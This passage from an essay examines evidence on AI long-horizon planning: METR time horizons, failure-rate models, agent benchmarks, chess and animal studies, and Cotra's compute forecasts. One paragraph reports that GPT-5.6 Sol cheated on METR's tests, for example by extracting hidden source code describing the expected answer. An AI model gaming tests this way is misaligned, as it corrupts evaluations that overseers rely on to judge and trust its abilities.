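The formula also leaves out recovery. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Then only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and half the runs last 693 steps instead of 69. Recovery is on the list of new demands, but here it has the same effect as a higher *p*. It becomes a separate problem if repairs get harder as a task gets longer, for example because a mistake made on the 5th isn't discovered until the 29th, after the vans have gone.

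### How METR measures long tasks

Most of the data on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent, meaning a model plus a scaffold, six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

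P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *50% time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

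These tasks still require knowledge and skill as well as planning. A person may need three hours because the job has many dependent stages, or because they have to read an unfamiliar manual that the model already knows. An agent may fail because it lost track of its plan or because it never understood the cryptography. A longer horizon shows that an agent can do harder work of this kind, but not how much of the improvement comes from better planning.

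The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it starts to fail.

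Measuring time horizons has since become even harder. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR doesn't trust any of these values.

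*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's next update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time barely changed in that analysis, but forecasters who extrapolate the trend also need to know what the horizons measure.

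### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the accumulation hypothesis to METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% horizon *h*:

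P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance depends only on the total time, not on how many steps the work is divided into.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The curve seemed to fit people less well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would have them succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This might mean that people recover better, though Ord noted that combining results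 from people of different abilities would also flatten the curve.

METR's 80% horizons can test the half-life model, which predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. All three models' figures come from METR's original suite, and those for GPT-5 are from METR's report as quoted in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
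|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far too high for Claude Opus 4.5. More generally, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. Any single estimate is noisy, but in every case the 80% horizon is shorter than a constant failure rate predicts.

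In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A re-analysis of METR's data had persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. It used a curve with an additional number, κ:

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

The number *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as a task goes on if κ is below 1. The estimated κ was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a κ more like a person's, and was puzzled that its fitted κ was typical of AI agents.

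If the failure rate really falls during a task, agents are more likely to finish long tasks than we would predict from the half-life. An agent might make most of its mistakes while it works out what the job involves, and few after that. But the same curve can appear even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

### Tasks of equal length aren't equally hard

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds at about 6% of hard one-hour tasks and 96% of easy ones, or 51% overall. On four-hour tasks, it fails at almost all the hard ones but succeeds at 84% of the easy ones, or 42% overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would have fallen from 51% to 7%. The combined results therefore suggest that the agent's failure rate drops sharply after the first hour, even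 though the rate is constant within each task. The agent's 50% horizon is about 66 minutes, from which the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, but the actual 80% horizon is about 11 minutes.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data suggests that it matters a lot. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds in all six runs on about a third, fails in all six on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them.

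Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves give little information about what happens during a task. When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve as a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. A better fit to the curve can't show which mixture produced it, because the curve combines changes in risk within a task with differences between tasks.

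Repeated runs give more information about whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, doing a one-hour task twice carries as much risk as doing a two-hour task once. The chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice should then equal the chance of succeeding at a two-hour task once, even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at both lengths. Suppose an agent succeeds at 45% of two-hour tasks. If it succeeds both times on 52% of one-hour tasks, the failure rate seems to rise during a task, and if it succeeds both times on only 38%, the rate seems to fall.

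Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rate that is neither constant nor falling. In the newer data, the results were the same for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. A task that takes a person twice as long may also be more than twice as hard for the agent, which would look like a rising failure rate. The analysis is a single-author preprint that depends on several assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, so it is better used as a warning against claims of falling risk than as proof of rising risk.

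Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed tasks by making the same task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 36 combinations of model and task, over 10,664 runs. It reports that success fell geometrically in 28 combinations, as it does when every step carries the same risk of failure. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply.

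The geometric results are good evidence for accumulation, at least on tasks that consist of similar steps. A sudden drop fits better with a model running out of something, such as space for its notes. This limit would create a new demand, but engineers can perhaps meet it with better memory, as the adapter did for GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3.

### Easy steps that add up to a business

Running a small business also consists mostly of easy steps, but earlier decisions keep affecting later ones. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee, in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, a model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then went off on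 a tangent and rarely recovered.

The long collapses look more like what Sinha and colleagues found, with one error making the next more likely, than like a small independent risk of a mistake each day. If the risks were independent, one bad order would cost some money and the next day would go on as normal. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between the collapses and when a model's context filled up, so more storage alone might not have prevented them.

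This supports the claim that recovery is a separate difficulty in long tasks. But the evidence is old, and Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning training removed a similar effect in their task, so current models may no longer collapse in the same way.

### Projects that aren't chains of steps

Research is harder to describe as a chain in which every step must succeed. When METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, experienced contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A failed idea doesn't end such a project, so finishing it depends more on choosing what to try next and knowing when to stop than on avoiding failure.

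METR compared how much improvement people and agents achieved for the same money in this contest. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000 per run and started from an already highly optimised program. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. In METR's earlier tests, agents had usually done well on small, cheap problems but fallen behind as budgets and difficulty grew. This pattern is what the new-demands hypothesis predicts, but the human costs are very uncertain and a single contest is a narrow test.

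Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a much more open task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two strong papers that hadn't been published yet, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but didn't make substantial progress on either research question.

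The contrast between the engineering and the research counts against the simplest version of accumulation. The agents had plenty of chances to break something in six days of work, and they still produced working experiments. But there were only two cases, and graders who have already answered a question may undervalue an unfamiliar approach to it. The result also doesn't show that length was the problem, since the agents might have chosen equally poor directions in an afternoon.

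METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which needn't take days. Models may therefore have poor judgement on short tasks too, and people may notice it mostly on long projects because those require more judgement.

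OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research, its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so a constant failure rate per hour would predict 21% success on them in October instead of 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25% on those that involved writing code for running finished models. Mixed difficulty therefore probably explains the slower decline here too.

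These success rates are low compared with METR's horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, because real work is messier. The paper is right that the gap is large. OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while even the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on METR's tasks was 11.3 hours. Task length can't explain this gap, because it appears between tasks of the same length.

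Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself had listed some of the likely reasons. Software can score all of METR's tasks, none involves interacting with other agents, and few have tight resource limits or severe consequences for a mistake. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. A house move has these difficulties in its first week, when the landlord doesn't reply, the budget is tight and nobody has said how much furniture the new flat will hold.

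The problem persists in better models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six of them on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). How well agents do therefore seems to depend on how well defined a task is at least as much as on how long it is. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a project that lasts for months usually starts with more left undecided.

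### Learning from results that arrive late

Learning to make a long plan might require something new even if carrying one out does not. DeepSeek's method gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, which works if the model can make enough attempts for the effects of luck to average out.

Suppose hiring the van early raises the chance of a successful move from 50% to 60%, and the household does it in half of its attempts. The household would need about 400 attempts to distinguish that difference from chance (by two standard errors). Detecting a gain of only one percentage point would take about 40,000. A computer can make 400 attempts at a mathematics problem quickly and check every answer. Four hundred house moves would take a month even if they all happened at once, and each would need a real flat.

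Ajeya Cotra's *effective horizon length* measures this difficulty for forecasts. It is the amount of experience needed in training to tell whether a change to the system helped. Because it applies to training, it can be long even for a task that a finished system would do in an hour.

Earlier rewards, such as the Sokoban network's point for each box, can shorten the wait for feedback, and so can a good value estimate. Both require someone or something to recognise progress before the result is known. That is easier in Sokoban than in a new line of research, and DeepSeek had trouble doing it even in mathematics.

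A model might also learn habits from quick tasks and apply them to slow ones, much as R1's training carried over to long, disguised planning problems. That result gives the accumulation hypothesis some support, but those problems had exact rules and a definite goal too. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble with much the same kind of work, so the cause could be either the vague goal or the long wait for a result.

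## What human and animal planning suggests

People plan house moves fairly well after only a few tries, even though the goal is vague and the results arrive late. Psychologists can't switch off a person's ability to look ahead, so they have had to separate it from judgement indirectly, often by studying chess players.

### What chess masters see at a glance

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978; Dutch original 1946), de Groot investigated why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. He analysed what players said while thinking aloud about a position. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters spent their time on better moves. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after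 five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

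Chase and Simon inferred that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master can recall 20 or more pieces, each item must contain four or five pieces. Remembering particular games didn't explain the result, because in a further test the master recognised four of nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the others (83% of pieces against 79%). The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that a later analysis of many studies found that experts have a slight advantage even on random boards, where a few familiar groups occur by chance.

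Chase and Simon tested how well players remember positions, which is different from choosing moves, and they tested only one player at each level. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested a skill closer to choosing a move. They gave 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the world's best, five seconds to look at a position and then asked who stood better and by how much. Differences in playing strength accounted for 44% of the variance in the players' errors. The task tests what AlphaGo Zero's designers called a value estimate, and stronger players evidently make better ones, although five seconds may leave time to look a move or two ahead.

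### Whether experts need time to think

If chess masters mostly recognise good moves, having less time to think should weaken their play only slightly. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon tested this in 1996 using the results of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in matches against four to eight strong opponents at once. He performed at a rating of 2,646, compared with his usual 2,750. Gobet and Simon considered the loss small and concluded that recognition was the main source of his skill.

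Critics thought the loss was large. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite a calculation that it would have dropped Kasparov from first to about 60th in the world. By the Elo formula, a player rated 104 points lower scores about 35% against the stronger one. (Gobet later added four more matches, which gave a median performance of 2,682.)

Vidulich and Tsang compared the same 20 grandmasters in two kinds of tournament. One allowed an average of three minutes per move and the other 7.5 seconds. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. At the faster pace, the average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn, and 18 of the 20 players did worse.

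Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst had earlier found a smaller effect. When grandmasters had about a sixth of their usual time, serious blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves. Gobet argued that this supports the recognition explanation, because a player who depended on search should suffer more from losing so much time.

Search improves more slowly with time than that argument requires, even when search matters a great deal. If a player considers three moves at each turn, examining a sixth as many positions reduces the search depth by only about 1.6 turns. Doubling the number of simulations gave only a small advantage even to Anthony and colleagues' first Hex program, which relied entirely on search. So search could play a large role even if players do only modestly worse under time pressure.

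Studying how a player's choice changes during thinking is more informative. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. According to Vidulich and Tsang's account, the final moves were better for both stronger and weaker players, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones.

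Chassy and colleagues point out that players usually spend a couple of minutes orienting themselves before they propose anything, so the first move mentioned wasn't pure intuition either. Moxley's comparison may therefore miss some of the benefit of thinking. The comparison also showed that stronger players' first ideas were already better, so the study supports both sides.

Players seem to know when search is worthwhile. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that players think longer when computation is more valuable. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. That fits AlphaGo Zero's trouble with ladders, since tactics depend on exact sequences that a general impression can get wrong.

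### Practice makes people look further ahead

De Groot did not find that masters searched deeper, perhaps partly because of the positions he used. Gobet and Campitelli used complex positions and found that stronger players searched faster, deeper and more widely. Strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied people while they learned a new game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

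The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. It evaluates a position by counting useful features, such as three pieces in a line with a gap, and multiplying each count by a weight. It then searches the most promising continuations and drops the rest. It sometimes leaves out a feature, to reproduce human-like mistakes. The model predicted about 41% of the moves that weren't used to fit it, far more than chance, and partly predicted how long people would think and where they would look.

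Thirty people played five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 points and overlooking fewer features for 46. People's weights for the features got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about seven points. In data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth also increased, but the weights improved, probably because these players had started with worse ones.

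Van Opheusden and colleagues can't observe planning depth directly, so they estimate it with a model. Their estimate of four to six moves is higher than people's own reports, and it falls if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. Estimated depth increases with practice whether or not the model stops early. In a separate experiment, people with more time per move planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features.

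Better recognition could explain the deeper search. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who take in these features faster can evaluate more positions per second, and so look further ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcome the study but call its game relatively simple. Chess has many features that people notice only after long experience, so judgement probably accounts for more of the improvement there.

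Gobet's own model of chess thinking also combines pattern recognition with search. The player recognises a pattern, which suggests a move, then imagines the resulting position and recognises patterns in that, much as AlphaGo Zero runs its network on each new position in the tree. Patterns can deepen the search by suggesting moves, or shorten it by making some positions easy to judge. The chess evidence therefore fits the decomposition view well, with the usual reservations about board games.

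### Habits and plans in the brain

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between habit and *model-based* choice. A habit is a tendency to repeat whatever was rewarded in a situation before, so it works like a learned policy. In model-based choice, a person or animal predicts where each action would lead and picks the one with the best result, which requires a world model and at least a short search.

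The distinction explains a result with rats. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes that food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. A moderately trained rat then presses less, even before it gets the food from the lever again, but a rat with much more training keeps pressing. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both methods and follows whichever is more reliable. Prediction works better early, when the animal has little experience to form a habit from. With enough practice, the habit becomes more reliable than a chain of predictions that may each be slightly wrong.

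In 2011, Daw and other colleagues published a test for people, now called the *two-step task*. Suppose a player chooses between a left door and a right door. The left door leads to the blue room 70% of the time and the red room 30% of the time, and the right door has the reverse odds. In each room, the player makes a second choice that may pay, and the chances of payment drift slowly.

The informative rounds are those where a door leads to its less usual room. If the player takes the left door, ends up in the red room and gets paid, a player acting on habit will tend to choose the left door again. But a player who knows the layout should now prefer the right door, because it leads to the red room more often. Suppose the player had expected a 50% chance of payment in either room and now expects 60% in the red one. The left door is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the right door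 is worth 0.57.

| What happened last time | Habit favours | Model-based choice favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, paid | Same door | Same door |
| Usual room, not paid | Other door | Other door |
| Unusual room, paid | Same door | Other door |
| Unusual room, not paid | Other door | Same door |

People's behavior reflected a mixture of the two methods. In brain scans, signals in the striatum, a region researchers had linked to habit learning, also reflected model-based predictions. The two methods may therefore be less separate in the brain than in theory.

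Later work made the behaviour harder to interpret. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a sophisticated habit can look like planning in some versions of the task. A player who learns the rule "when the red room is paying, go right" will switch doors correctly without predicting anything. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions made almost entirely model-based choices. Some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have come from people who misunderstood the game.

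*Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* also points out that the task requires only two steps and that a person can consider every possibility. The task can show that people use a world model, but not how they cope when there are too many sequences to check. It also does not support the stronger claim that a world model needs something other than learning, because players learn the layout of the rooms from instructions and practice.

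### Ravens and their tools

Squirrels store nuts for the winter, but they may do so by instinct, without predicting that they will be hungry. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested five ravens on tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. The birds first learned to open a puzzle box with a particular tool. Later, the experimenters showed them the box without the tool, then took the box away. After a delay, they offered the birds the tool on a tray with several useless objects, and 15 minutes later they brought the box back.

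The ravens chose the tool about four times in five. They also did well when they had to wait 17 hours to use it, and when they had to choose a token they could later exchange for food. They often took the tool even when the tray included a small piece of food they could eat at once. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan flexibly, as great apes can.

Johan Lind disputed this conclusion in 2018 with a simulation, in *What can associative learning do for planning?* His simulated animal has no world model and never looks ahead. It learns two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of doing *B* when it perceives *S*. The other, *w*, is the value that a perceived thing has acquired by leading to something good. When *B* leads from *S* to *S′*, both move towards the value of *S′*:

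Δ*v*(*S*, *B*) = α [*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α [*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

The inborn value *u* is high for food and zero for a tool. The learning rate α can differ between the two rules.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the food is worth 10. The first time a bird uses the tool at the box to get the food, the value of being at the box with the tool rises from 0 to 5. The second time, it rises to 7.5. If the bird then picks up the tool and this leads to being at the box with it again, picking up the tool gains a value of 3.75. The tool is now more attractive than a scrap of food worth 2, although the bird has made no prediction about tomorrow.

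The ravens had learned to use the tool before the main test, so they could have formed such values by then. When Lind simulated the training and the tests, his learner reproduced the main patterns in the raven results and in those of an earlier ape study. The ravens' choices therefore don't rule out this kind of learning, much as a strong move doesn't prove that a chess network looked ahead. The simulation doesn't prove that ravens learn this way.

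To help separate the explanations, experimenters could train birds with two tools and two boxes until both tools had earned the same rewards, then let them know which box would return. A bird with only a general liking for useful tools wouldn't know which one to take. Markus Boeckle and colleagues ran roughly this test with New Caledonian crows in 2020, and the crows chose the right tool for the coming task. However, an animal could also choose correctly because it had learned to associate each box with its tool, so the combination of box and tool should ideally be new to it.

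The other test would repeat the rat experiment over a longer delay. After training, the experimenters would make the food in the box unpleasant to the bird and then offer the tool. A bird that predicts the result should leave the tool the first time. Lind's learner would still pick it up, because the tool keeps its stored value until the bird has used it and found the food unpleasant.

Brain recordings provide some evidence about planning that we can't get from behaviour. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus normally fire when the rat is in a particular place. Studies that van Opheusden and colleagues cite found that these cells can also fire in sequence for places along a route the rat hasn't taken yet. Researchers have linked such activity to the rat pausing at a fork. But the rat may not use this activity to choose a route, just as a network may not use the information that a probe finds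 in it.

### Whether evolution found planning hard

The blogger Peter McCluskey infers from nature that long-term planning is difficult. He finds few species that do anything requiring a plan more than a few days ahead, and he suspects that beavers' dams and squirrels' stores depend on instincts that the animals couldn't adapt to a new task. Human success suggests that general planning is valuable, so natural selection should have favoured it, yet it took a very long time to appear. Infants would also benefit from being able to plan, but they need years to develop the ability. He concludes that AI might need longer training, or more varied contact with the world, than developers could provide within ten years. (He went on to forecast a period of capable but short-sighted AI.)

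The rarity of long-term planning among animals is weak evidence that it is difficult, because an ability may also be rare when it isn't worth the resources it uses. A mouse that will probably die within a year gains little from a two-year plan, and a large brain uses a lot of energy. Instinct can also produce the same behaviour with fewer resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a 2021 written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that people don't plan how to walk. They learned as babies by falling over, and ancestors who fell over more often left fewer descendants. Similarly, evolution may have done the beaver's planning in advance, which would be a form of amortised planning.

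The argument from childhood has a similar weakness, because a skill can develop late without requiring an exceptional kind of intelligence. Human babies take about a year to walk, for example, while foals walk within hours of birth. Children have to learn what things cost, how long tasks take and how other people behave before they can plan a month ahead. *Distinct developmental trajectories* found that the components of planning don't all develop together, so a child may plan badly because one of them is still immature. McCluskey also took his account of the ages at which children learn to plan from ChatGPT, which makes the details less reliable.

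The opposing argument is that humans have had little time to evolve elaborate new mental machinery. Their lineage split from that of chimpanzees only about six or seven million years ago, which is a few hundred thousand generations. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same general layout. On this argument, people plan with mostly the same machinery as other apes, enlarged and slightly altered, so an AI system with an ape's other abilities may need little more to plan for the long term.

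This argument shows at most that the last step was short. If rats already imagine routes before they take them, the basic machinery for planning may be much older than apes and could have taken a very long time to evolve. Both arguments could then be right, if planning evolved slowly at first and was then extended quickly. A small genetic change can also have a large effect, so a difference that evolved recently isn't necessarily simple to reproduce.

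Some of the difference may come from culture rather than the brain. Ngo attributed part of humanity's rapid rise to a sharp cultural shift, and he thought that AI training would involve nothing similar. He argued that humans would have developed more gradually if they could have learned from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky replied that AI development would probably have sudden thresholds of its own. If Ngo is right about culture, a person's ability to plan a house move comes partly from calendars, checklists and advice from people who have already moved. Language models learn much of that knowledge from text during training, whereas our ancestors had to invent it.

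Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether AI could improve by using more computation. Yudkowsky thought this would let machines advance faster than human brains had, because people can't enlarge their brains when a problem is hard. Ngo objected that it was difficult at the time to make a trained network use more computation while working on a problem. Yudkowsky expected developers to replace any design with that limitation. Reasoning models have since largely overcome it.

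Yudkowsky nevertheless distrusted biological comparisons as a way to estimate what AI needs. He pointed out that brains and computers use energy through such different processes that we can infer little about the consumption of one from the other. The same caution applies to planning. Evolution had to produce animals that could move, feed and avoid predators before any of them could plan for next year, while AI developers had strong chess programs long before they had robots that could clear a table. Abilities that evolved late, such as long-term planning, may therefore appear early in AI.

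Direct tests of machines now provide better evidence than either evolutionary argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with disguised planning problems and GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games would have surprised anyone who expected planning to be hard for machines because animals rarely plan. There is still little direct evidence about projects that last months, and people remain the best example of a system that can learn to carry them out after only a few attempts. Their example proves that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show how much of the ability comes from evolution, how much comes from upbringing, or whether training could replace both.

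## What each view implies for when advanced AI arrives

Anyone who predicts when advanced AI will arrive must assume something about how machines will learn to carry out projects that last for months. Only some forecasters state this assumption.

### Counting the missing ideas

In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He considered the 10% figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

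Karnofsky gave expert surveys little weight because he suspected that most people had answered them off the cuff. He relied more on a list of "core open problems" that Amodei, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and three other researchers were drawing up. These were kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines couldn't. The list didn't seem especially long, and some of the problems seemed like they might share a solution. None clearly required a decade of trial and error or direct study of the brain. He thought that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more advances of similar importance, might be enough.

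The forecast depends heavily on the length of such a list. Suppose each missing idea has an 80% chance of turning up within 20 years, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all in that time is 51% for three ideas, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty. Planning adds little to the list on the decomposition view, but on the separate-capacity view it might add several entries, such as causal world models and the invention of sub-goals. Karnofsky didn't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerned planning. They also can't score his estimate yet, because the 20 years end in 2036.

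### Whether long plans need long lessons

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the list of ideas with a quantity of computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She used the human brain, the genome and evolution as rough guides. Her main formula is

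training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. *H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier work. The model therefore needs *K* × *P*^α lessons, each of length *H*, and each second of a lesson takes *F* operations.

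One of her examples is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed about 3 billion parameters, 10^11 operations per second and hour-long lessons. With *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion lessons, or 2 × 10^25 operations, which she priced at $200 million. If one-minute lessons were enough, training would cost about $3 million.

Cotra assumed that a transformative AI model would do about ten times as much computing as a human brain. She was most uncertain about *H*, so she divided its possible values into three ranges.

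| Hypothesis | Range of *H* | Median *H* | Median training computation | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 operations | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 operations | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 operations | 15% |

(Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long range, which must be a mistake, because the median is one year only if the range starts at 12 days.) The remaining 35% went to other biological comparisons and to the possibility that none of them was high enough.

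As Cotra pointed out, the short and medium hypotheses hold only if AI can transform the world without planning far ahead, or if developers can train it to plan far ahead without using many long training tasks. The long hypothesis assumes that such tasks are necessary. Cotra took it seriously mainly because she thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that natural selection had shaped this ability over generations lasting months or years.

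She also listed several possible shortcuts. A developer could train a model on short steps of reasoning, combine them in a long argument or a tree search, and then train the model to imitate the result, as in expert iteration and MuZero. This applies the decomposition view to training. In another shortcut, closer to the absorption view, a model learns a method from small problems that also works on large ones, as it might with the rules of arithmetic. People could also reward behaviour whose benefits come much later, just as small children do their homework for their parents' approval long before they could discover its value themselves.

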